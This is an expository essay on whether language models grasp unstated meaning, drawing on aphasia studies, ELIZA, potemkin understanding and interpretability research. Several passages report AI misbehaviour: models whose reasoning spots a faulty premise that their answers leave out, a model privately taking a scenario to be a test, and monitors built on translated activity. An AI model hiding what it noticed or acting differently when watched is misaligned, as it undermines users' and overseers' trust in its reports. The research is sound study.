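For *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five small models systematically, rather than searching for damage that imitates a patient, and recorded the symptoms in 112,426 outputs. Every symptom on their list appeared, but in proportions unlike those in people. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, while trouble finding words appeared in 0.3% of the models' outputs and 22.2% of the human samples.

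Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted the pattern of a classic aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did. Some of the looping occurred because the models always chose the most probable next word, and larger models might fail in other ways. Still, this comparison is better evidence about how models fail than finding a single similarity would be. It suggests that the familiar kinds of aphasia depend heavily on how human brains are organised and are not simply what happens when any language system is damaged.

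### Comparing a working model with a patient

Some researchers see the likeness to aphasia in undamaged models. Chatbots can be fluent and wrong, which resembles *receptive* aphasia, the group that includes Wernicke's. In *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (2025), Takamitsu Watanabe and colleagues looked for the same likeness in internal activity. They treated both brain scans and models as networks that move between states, and measured how often each network changed state and how long it stayed in each one. In people with receptive aphasia, both measures tended to be either very high or very low. Four language models showed a similar pattern, and the researchers concluded that the models and people with receptive aphasia process information in similar ways.

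Their four models included GPT-2, which becomes incoherent within a few paragraphs, and Llama 3.1, which can answer detailed questions about a long document. If the pattern reflected poor comprehension, it should be much weaker in Llama 3.1. Both models show it, which suggests that it comes from something else they share, perhaps the way such networks are built. Very different systems can also produce similar statistics, so the similarity is weak evidence that they work the same way.

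A model's resemblance to patients would be more informative if it covered a whole pattern of successes and failures. Nearly all the people with right-side strokes who read metaphors literally had other weaknesses that could explain this, and some could no longer suppress the first meaning that came to mind. Many language models also take "some" literally, but they tend to do so more after longer reasoning. A model that starts with the implied meaning and then reasons its way to the literal one has a different problem from a patient who can't set aside the literal meaning.

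A close match also wouldn't settle how intelligent a model is. The man who passed Varley and Siegal's tests could hardly use language, and someone who misses a hint after a stroke may still run a business. A tester could check whether a model shares a patient's difficulty with hints by giving both the stories about the broken heater. A patient who takes every remark literally will miss the request when the friend doesn't know the heater is broken. A chatbot that treats too many remarks as requests will offer to turn the heater on even when she has just said that it doesn't work.

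## Why fluent answers look like understanding

An offer to turn on a broken heater is an easy mistake to spot. Many others are harder to spot because readers assume that somebody meant something by the words and supply whatever links that meaning requires. If a program had produced "There is a garage round the corner" by picking sentences at random, Grice's driver would still have inferred, entirely on his own, that he could buy petrol there.

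### ELIZA

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw this happen at MIT in the 1960s with ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot. Users typed remarks to it and it replied roughly as a psychotherapist would. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, shows how one of its rules would handle the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program looks up each word in a list of keywords and finds "you".
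2. It tries the patterns stored under that keyword. One consists of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. The rule for that pattern drops the first part and puts the third into a fixed frame, "What makes you think I ... you".
4. The program prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The rule does not depend on the meaning of "hate". If a user typed "It seems that you photocopy me", the same rule would produce "What makes you think I photocopy you".

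When ELIZA found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user complains that her boyfriend made her come to the session, later talks about her father, and then types the single word "Bullies." ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program had only retrieved an earlier line, and the user had to work out the connection, but the question reads like a therapist's insight about the men in her life.

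Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy as the setting for ELIZA because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. He wrote that users credit the other party with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability", all of which they contribute themselves. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, he saw many of the students and colleagues who talked to ELIZA begin to form emotional attachments to it. By 1976 he was calling such reactions "powerful delusional thinking". These were his own observations, without counts or a comparison group.

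Weizenbaum proposed judging understanding by whether the listener draws valid conclusions from what it is told, which is a better test than whether it can keep a conversation going. ELIZA would fail this test because it could have brought up the boyfriend again even if the user had admitted to inventing him.

### When careful reading was enough

In 2019 the writer Sarah Constantin argued that text from GPT-2 passed as human because people skim. The samples that OpenAI published had the style and key words of real news stories and novels, but she found contradictions when she read them closely. In one, unicorns named after their "distinctive horn" had four horns. In another, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. She noticed the absurdities in a passage on Spanish history, which interested her, but missed them in one about video games, which didn't. Some of her acquaintances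 found nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws.

This is informal evidence, but it fits what is known about how people read damaged text. Someone who strongly expects a news story to make sense may correct a contradiction as automatically as they would a typing error.

Her remedy was to read more attentively, but that is no longer enough. Current models rarely contradict themselves within a few lines, and a failure of inference may not show in the text. A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash may point out that 50 metres takes a minute and that walking saves fuel. These statements are true and consistent, so a reader will notice the mistake only by remembering that the car has to be at the car wash too.

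Even an expert may be unable to follow the whole argument in a difficult technical answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes that, in fields like mathematics and programming, people judge specific alleged errors instead of trying to certify entire solutions. A person who couldn't have checked a long proof unaided may still be able to tell that a particular step is wrong.

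### Who ascribes understanding to chatbots

The number of people who see a mind in a chatbot depends heavily on what they are asked. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. Of these, 57% chose a rating above the minimum, but the median was 6. Ratings averaged 59 for abilities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and 12 for feelings such as fear and hope.

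In a 2026 survey of 1,000 people who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 43% agreed that "AI understands me as a person", according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. The respondents had chosen to use AI this way, so they don't represent users in general.

People who say in a survey that a chatbot is conscious may not believe it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) lists ten attitudes that could lie behind such an answer. Some people may give the answer they think the researcher expects, while others may be showing loyalty to an online community or playing along, as they would with a fictional character. Results from Colombatto and colleagues support this caution. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted it more in general, but were no more likely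 to take its advice.

Several things make people more inclined to see a chatbot as human or conscious, but fluency may not be one of them. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that had different instructions. For about half the participants, the instructions varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was, with coherence counted as part of competence. The table shows how much people's ratings changed, on a seven-point scale, between the lowest and highest levels of each.

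| | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| More warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| More competence | no reliable change | +2.3 |

Coherent, capable answers made people trust the chatbot more but didn't make it seem more human. That trust may be justified, since a more capable chatbot deserves more of it.

First-person remarks also seem to matter. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, reports that people ascribe more experience to a model when it uses phrases like "I might be wrong", adopts an emotional tone or refers to its own past. This finding doesn't show how much the word "I" contributes by itself.

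Futurism's *For most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality* reports a 2024 study of 300 people in the United States in which those who used ChatGPT more were more likely to regard it as conscious. This may be because people who find chatbots lifelike use them more. But Colombatto and colleagues cite another study in which reading three answers from a model raised people's estimates of its mental capacities, so exposure probably has some effect.

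Reading about AI in human terms seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles that described how models "think and make the decisions they do", or versions that referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs and safety testing. Articles warning of disaster did change people's views, so the experiment could detect an effect. With 815 participants, a large immediate effect of the wording is unlikely, though the questions were not about whether AI has a mind.

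### Trust in wrong answers

There is little direct evidence that confident wording makes people trust wrong answers. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), 35.5% of 1,500 users said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. F-Secure sells security products, and people may check hesitant answers just as rarely.

Colombatto and colleagues tested how people use advice attributed to ChatGPT. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw "ChatGPT's choice", and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people's own first answers. When the advice differed from their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy didn't improve, because the advice was no more reliable than their own answers.

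The advice contained no explanation or expression of confidence. The name ChatGPT may have been enough to persuade people, although the study didn't test whether they would have switched as often for advice from a person. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often.

### Potemkin understanding

Readers may also conclude too much from one correct answer. If a student can define a haiku, her teacher will usually assume that she can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumption works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define haiku wrongly and write them wrongly, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand in other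 ways, they could answer the same questions correctly without having grasped the concept. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages that were said to be only façades.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then had each model use the concepts it had defined correctly.

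| Task | Example | Published rate | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a partly hidden haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The published error rate for classification, 0.55, is twice the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would score 1. A reader who takes 0.55 to be the share of wrong answers will think the models did much worse than they did.

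The models were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each one to write examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in separate queries whether each text was an example. The second answer contradicted the first about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and under 2% of the time for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

The main weakness is that nobody gave the tasks to people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they chose the examples themselves. Some tasks were also hard for other reasons. One required a table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no repeated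 numbers. A person could understand the concept and still get the arithmetic wrong. Two models failed every game-theory task of this kind, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when inventing examples of psychological biases.

The study shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, though it leaves open whether people fail in the same way. Recall could explain why a model defines a concept correctly but fails to use it, since definitions of well-known concepts appear in many texts but the particular examples may not.

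Newer models show a similar gap on visual puzzles. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) added five other tests of the same rule, such as writing a program for it, repairing a faulty example and working backwards from the result. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%.

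Part of that drop occurs because five tests offer more chances to fail than one. The researchers also didn't test people on the five uses, and most of the models had little time to reason. But the researchers then took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave it new examples of the same rules. Over ten rounds, it failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles. One impressive answer is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since even a model that had used a rule correctly in five ways often failed when the examples changed.

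### Whether a model's reasons are its real reasons

A convincing explanation can make an answer look inferred when it wasn't. Perplexity's Sonar gave the same argument about pollution for both answers to the car-wash question, so that argument can't have determined which answer it gave.

The final answer may also leave out something in the model's written reasoning. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models requests for recommendations that rested on faulty premises. In 21% of responses from seven reasoning models (6,625 of 31,172), the reasoning identified the faulty premise but the answer didn't mention it. Users who saw only the answer would have thought the model had missed the problem. The same thing happened in the data-analysis tasks with ambiguous column names.

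These results are about omissions, so they don't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer. The reasoning can influence the answer, as when an added opening sentence about the speaker's intentions changed how Qwen3.5-9B interpreted "some". But a model could also settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it.

A user can test a chatbot's stated reason by changing a fact the reason depends on. If the chatbot recommends a restaurant "because it is quiet", she can ask again and say that she likes noise. If the recommendation and the rest of the explanation stay the same, quietness probably wasn't the reason.

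### Dismissing a correct inference

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a system can't be intelligent if its workings can be explained. Weizenbaum predicted that once he had explained ELIZA, "its magic crumbles away" and readers would stop regarding it as intelligent. That was the right response to ELIZA, because its rules didn't use the meaning of "hate". People often argue in the same way that language models can't infer anything because they only predict the next word.

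A language model predicts the next word whether its answer is right or wrong, so we can't use this fact to tell which answers involve inference. Claude Opus 4.6 produced its answers one token at a time when it distinguished between collecting a couch and collecting a lamp. To predict the right word, it had to respond to the difference between the two tasks. We learn very little about what a model can do from knowing that it predicts words, whereas we can predict how ELIZA will fail from knowing that it used fixed patterns.

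Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that calling a model "just autocomplete" and calling it "a mind" are the same kind of mistake, because each treats a real feature of the technology as a complete description of it. He suggests asking which tasks a system can reliably perform, and separately what sort of agency we are attributing to it. Keeping these questions separate seems right for unstated meaning, since someone can accept that a chatbot worked out why a user mentioned a museum's closing day without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs or feelings.

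*Three frameworks for AI mentality* presents an argument for the stronger conclusion that ChatGPT has something like beliefs and goals. People can predict what it will write by treating it as a helpful assistant that has beliefs and goals, and on this argument the simplest explanation of their success is that it has something like them. This isn't conclusive, since readers can also predict what a character in a novel will do. But anyone who dismisses every correct answer as a coincidence still has to explain why the predictions succeed.

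People also dismiss models because odd failures spread widely, while ordinary successes, such as giving sensible directions, are rarely shared. GPT-5 usually got the car-wash question right, so a screenshot of one of its failures would have given a misleading impression.

Sometimes the test is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that specialists found errors in 21 of the 56 problems they examined from a set of research-level physics challenges. They repaired 19 and discarded two. A model that failed one of these problems may have given a reasonable answer to a badly stated question. The same can happen in tests of implied meaning, where the official answer is often only the most likely reading.

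Rejecting a correct inference can also cause problems. A visitor who dismisses a chatbot as "only autocomplete" and ignores its warning that the museum is closed on Mondays may make a wasted trip.

### Checking an impressive answer

Suppose a visitor asks a chatbot which bus will get her to the museum by four on Monday, and it warns her that the museum may be closed. She is impressed and wants to know whether it would have given the same warning for another day.

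She should first write down what would count as failure. For example, she might decide that the chatbot fails if it warns her roughly as often about a Saturday visit as about a Monday one. If she doesn't decide this beforehand, she may excuse whatever it does, taking a warning about Saturday as sensible caution and the lack of one about Monday as confidence that the museum is open.

Next, she should vary the prompt. She could ask ten times about Monday and ten times about Saturday, in a new chat each time. If the chatbot warns her nine times about Monday and eight times about Saturday, its selectivity is only 0.1, and it probably warns everyone. If it warns her nine times about Monday and once about Saturday, its selectivity is 0.8. She could also put the same condition into a different task, such as planning a whole day out. Beger and colleagues found that testing GPT-5.4 on five different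 uses of a rule exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they tested one use five times.

Finally, she should score the answers without seeing the explanations. A friend could copy out only the recommended plan and any warning, remove the day, and shuffle the replies for her to mark as "warned" or "didn't warn" before she learns which day each was for. This keeps a well-written explanation from earning credit for a poor answer. Automated graders can make that mistake too. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of scientific ideas, reports that an early version of its grader rewarded proposals for naming many specific things, even when they only restated known mechanisms.

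She can read the explanations afterwards. If the chatbot's warning about Monday was based on the assumption that the buses didn't run, it gave the right warning for the wrong reason, and it may not warn her next time if she says she is going by car.

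## What evidence from inside a model can add

The visitor can find out whether the chatbot's warning depends on the day by asking about Monday and Saturday. She can't find out this way how the chatbot gets from "Monday" to "closed", because different processes can produce the same answers. A well-known example from the early 1900s is Clever Hans, a horse who tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for seven times two. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, recounts how investigators tested Hans with and without blinkers, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was reacting to cues that people gave unintentionally.

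Grzankowski concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers, so researchers should look inside language models instead of relying on conversation. But the investigators worked out Hans's method by changing the test conditions, without examining his brain. Looking inside is most useful for questions that such tests leave open, like whether a model reached a correct answer through a step that doesn't appear in its output.

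### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, which make up its internal activity. Researchers can record these numbers exactly and use them in two ways.

*Reading out* means finding a pattern in a model's internal activity that correlates with something of interest. Suppose researchers record the activity on 500 messages from users in a hurry and 500 from users who aren't. They then train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using only the recorded activity. If the probe also works on new messages, the activity contains information about whether the user is in a hurry.

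*Intervention* means changing a model's internal activity to see whether its answer changes as predicted. For example, researchers might weaken the "hurry" pattern while the model reads an impatient message, then check whether its reply gets longer.

Reading information out of a model with a probe is weak evidence by itself, partly because the model may not use that information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't learn her age from her bones. The probe may also make the inference itself. If a user mentions a ward and a night shift, a probe could combine the two clues to infer that the user is a nurse, even if the model never did.

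Researchers who look inside a model can also find patterns by chance. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers many spots, and if each of 1,000 has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look active. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that AI research has the same problem. Probes and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks that had random settings and so had learned nothing.

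The warning also covers some causal analyses, so evidence from interventions can mislead too. The proposed remedy is to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report how uncertain it is. An intervention is also stronger evidence if researchers predict beforehand which new answer the model will give. Almost any damage can stop a model from giving the right answer, but damage is unlikely to make it give the predicted one.

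### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers at Anthropic made a prediction of this kind about Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The text never names Texas. The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

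The researchers investigated in four steps:

1. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. It consists of 30 million *features*, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They labelled the relevant features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped those with related meanings.
2. They traced how the groups affected one another. "Dallas" strengthened "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together strengthened "say Austin".
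3. They went back to the real model and suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" did the reverse.
4. They analysed the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, which gave them a group for California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California".

| Change to the model's activity | Completion |
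|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last row is the most informative, because nothing in the sentence about Dallas would suggest Sacramento, the capital of California. The researchers also settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They consider the change in the model's output the most important check, because some of the effects on other features follow automatically from how they intervene.

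So the model did form an unstated intermediate step, and that step affected its answer. This counts against the view that such answers are always recalled whole. But recall also played a part, because the researchers found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas" and operated at the same time. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. It also creates internal activity that ordinary text might never produce, and some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

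Inferring what a speaker means takes more than working out that Dallas is in Texas, which is true no matter who asks or why. To interpret Barb's remark that she has to work, Alan must consider why she mentions it. The Dallas example is closer to a question with an unspoken condition, such as the car-wash question, because the model needs a fact that the prompt leaves out. But the phrase "the state containing Dallas" specifies which fact to look for, while nothing in the car-wash question indicates that the car's location matters.

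### Tracking what characters believe

A model could score high on false-belief tests by keeping track of what each character knows or by following a familiar script. To find out which, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal workings of three open models, mainly Llama 3 70B.

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. If a tester asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the model should answer "coffee". The researchers hypothesized that the model first identifies where the answer is in the story, here the second drink, and only then retrieves what that drink was.

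To test this, they used a second story with different drinks and the order reversed, so Carla filled her cup first, with tea. They took the model's activity just before it answered in the second story and copied it into the same point in the first, one layer at a time. Copying activity from after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, since the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying activity from layers 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer".

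"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, but the model should give it if the copied activity represented "the first drink", because beer is the first drink in the story the model was reading. Neither a memorised script about characters and containers nor activity that already represented the word "tea" would produce that answer.

This is strong evidence about how the model connects people, objects and drinks, but weaker evidence about belief. Carla's belief about her own cup is true, so the same two stages would also answer the simpler question of what the cup contains. Another experiment bears more directly on what characters know. Some stories stated whether one character could see the other, and the researchers had told the model to answer "unknown" when a character couldn't know something. When they copied in the activity from a sentence saying the character could see the other, the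 model's answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink.

The researchers found the same mechanism in a second collection of stories. But they analysed only stories where the model had answered correctly, and those stories stated who could see what. In conversation, a listener usually has to work that out. Prakash and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that used simple probes to read characters' beliefs from models' activity, and found that altering the activity substantially changed scores on theory-of-mind tests.

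### User intent and implicature

Researchers studying how models handle implicature and irony have mostly looked at the models' answers. In work they call preliminary, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) came closer to examining how a model processes a user's intent. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

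The researchers traced the drop to an interaction between features that detect harm and features involved in refusal, which made the model pay less attention to the correct option. Counteracting a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, restoring about 87% of the loss. So the information about the user's purpose changed the answer through a mechanism the researchers could identify and largely block. But the user had stated that purpose. Repeating the experiment with users who only hint at their plans would test whether the model can infer their purpose.

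Other tools can detect things that the user hasn't stated. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from that description. A closer match between the rebuilt and original activity implies that the description preserved more information. Some descriptions mentioned a user's occupation or gender when the context implied it. Others indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 took a situation to be a test, although it hadn't said so.

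However, the training did not reward descriptions for being true. The describer is also a language model, so it may infer the user's occupation from clues that the original model did not combine. Because of problems like this, the researchers checked their case studies with independent methods.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, introduces a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. For a given internal state, the lens lists the words which that state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, on average across 1,000 varied texts. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway", which was in neither the instruction nor the reply. In models trained as assistants, words for reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared on the list while the model was still reading the user's message. Ayonrinde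 and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since reported a version of the lens that finds intermediate steps more reliably.

An early sympathetic reaction could be a response to what the user needs or just to the word "funeral". The paper reports that suppressing the representations found by the lens left models fluent but worse at complex reasoning, so models use them for something. Showing that a model uses one of them to interpret a speaker would require a narrower intervention.

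The car-wash question would suit such an experiment. A tester could record a model's activity when the user is going to wash the car and when the user is going to buy a gift card, find the part that differs, and copy the gift-card version of it into the car-wash run. If that part represents the need for the car, the model should now recommend walking but still describe a trip to wash the car. For implicature, the tester could replace the activity for "she has marked every paper" with that for "she has marked half of them", and see whether the model stops taking "some passed" to imply "not all".

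### Concepts, facts and principles

Suppose an experiment like that succeeded. Whether the model then *understood* anything would depend on what understanding requires. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own sign inside a model:

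- **Conceptual:** the model has one internal feature for the many ways in which a thing can appear.
- **Factual:** it connects features to represent how things are, and updates the connections when things change. They call this state-of-the-world understanding.
- **Principled:** it has a compact mechanism that covers many facts, so it no longer has to store each one.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first kind is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz accept that this correlation isn't enough to make the feature *about* the bridge, because any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal patterns that correlate with things in the world. They add that the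 feature must also help to cause the model's behaviour and explain its success.

When Anthropic forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature. It shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but such an extreme setting is a poor guide to what the feature normally does, and the resulting answer was false. The Dallas swap is more convincing because the rest of the model still worked sensibly with the substituted U.S. state.

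They point to *grokking* as evidence of principled understanding. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its internal workings typically become simpler as this happens.

In the car wash example, the concept is a car wash, however the user describes it. The fact is that the car has to be there to be washed. The principle is that anything that needs a service has to be where the service is provided, which also applies to a dog at the groomer's and a coat at the dry cleaner's. Models that recommend walking to the car wash usually have the fact, since they produce it when asked.

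In behavioural tests, the same model handles one unspoken condition and misses the next. Beckmann and Queloz have a good explanation, which is that cruder mechanisms, such as memorised phrases and rules of thumb, can keep operating in a model alongside better ones. A model can therefore follow a rule of thumb about short distances and recommend walking to a nearby car wash, even though it also represents what washing a car involves. Beckmann and Queloz advise asking which mechanisms carry out a particular task, instead of whether language models in general understand.

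### Using a map and making one

Even a feature that passes all these tests supports only some conclusions about what a model can do. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can plan journeys that the mapmaker never thought of, and they give the same answers to every question about the map. Each then receives reports on all fifteen possible connections between six places in another area. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep using the old one.

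Wu argues that even using a representation well doesn't show that a system can acquire new ones. Wu grants that the map has meaning and that the system reasons with it, so stronger evidence that a model uses a feature wouldn't rebut the argument. Wu separates five kinds of evidence, which the examples below apply to a user whose family says "the kettle looks lonely" when somebody wants tea.

| What the evidence establishes | Example |
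|---|---|
| Tracking | The model's activity differs between hints and plain remarks |
| Application | It responds correctly to new hints of a familiar kind |
| Acquisition from a description | The user explains the family's phrase, and the model can then use it |
| Acquisition from observations | The model works out the phrase from a few conversations |
| Retention and reuse | It still understands the phrase later |

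Success in one row doesn't guarantee success in the next. A model could understand millions of conventional hints because it learned from people who used them, yet fail to understand a private one. This doesn't show that current models would fail, but a tester can find out by inventing a phrase and seeing what the model does.

Wu's argument also supports part of what critics want to deny. A model that learned from human writing how to interpret hints may interpret one that no human has written, just as a person who bought a map can still discover a route that nobody else knows.

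### How much researchers can see

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The method also studies an imperfect substitute for the model, which takes as given the parts that move information between words. So the model might have had a "Texas" step even if they had not found one.

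An intervention that doesn't change a model's answer is also hard to interpret, because the model recalls a fact by several paths, and blocking one may leave the others to supply the answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, the smallest units of a network. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so researchers can still make sense of them.

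Two leading teams have turned away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but they are making progress in translating its activity into text. Anthropic already builds monitors on such translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

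Lindsey also says this work is becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The more a model does this, the less its written reasoning reveals about how it interpreted a request.

Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanation, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers. He attributes the tangled appearance of early networks largely to design flaws and weak tools. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, researchers would still have to find out which neurons led a model to take a particular remark as a hint.

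For now, researchers can best use a translation of a model's activity as a source of hypotheses. If the translation includes the possibility that the museum is shut, they can remove the corresponding part of the activity and see whether the model still gives the warning.

### Why we don't ask this of people

Grzankowski argues that it is fair to ask for evidence from inside a model, even though we credit a friend with taking a hint without examining her brain, because we already have the equivalent for people. When a child passes a false-belief test, we know that she has the same kind of brain as adults who clearly understand beliefs, and that she shares their evolutionary history. It is therefore reasonable to explain her success in the same way as theirs. We can say something similar, with less confidence, about a crow that bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle. A language model has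 neither our kind of brain nor our evolutionary history, and it was trained on a large part of the internet, so it may pass the same test by drawing on similar text.

That is a good reason to draw weaker conclusions from the same score, but not to withhold all credit until someone has looked inside the model. People recognised understanding in one another from behaviour long before they knew what brains did, and a model can also build up a record of behaviour. Internal evidence is most valuable when that record is limited or when the model may have been trained on the test.

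## Whether inferring unstated meaning amounts to intelligence

Suppose a model does build up a good record. It takes hints, notices that a museum will be closed, and asks which draft to delete. Someone who concludes that it is intelligent is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The model responds as someone who had grasped the unstated meaning would.
2. The best explanation is that it inferred the meaning.
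3. Inference of this kind is a mark of intelligence.

A person can reject any one of these claims and accept the others. Some critics think models fail too often, some think they succeed by a simpler method, and some think they infer well enough but still understand nothing.

The claim about behaviour is true of some models on some tasks. Gemini-3.5-Flash interpreted irony in television dialogues better than native speakers did, while GPT-5.4 missed more than half the cases in which something had to be at the destination, such as the car at the car wash. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe similarly mixed results in research on reasoning, theory of mind and deception. Models solve tasks that researchers once thought required humanlike cognition, but they also fail in ways that show they differ from people. The claim is therefore safest when it is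 limited to one model and one kind of unstated meaning. It also has to cover whether the model changes its answer when the facts change, as a person who had understood the meaning would.

### Block's machine

The best-known objection to the step from behaviour to inference is Ned Block's lookup machine, which he describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In principle, programmers could build it like this:

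1. They list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words.
2. They keep only the conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line.
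4. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, prints the fourth, and so on.

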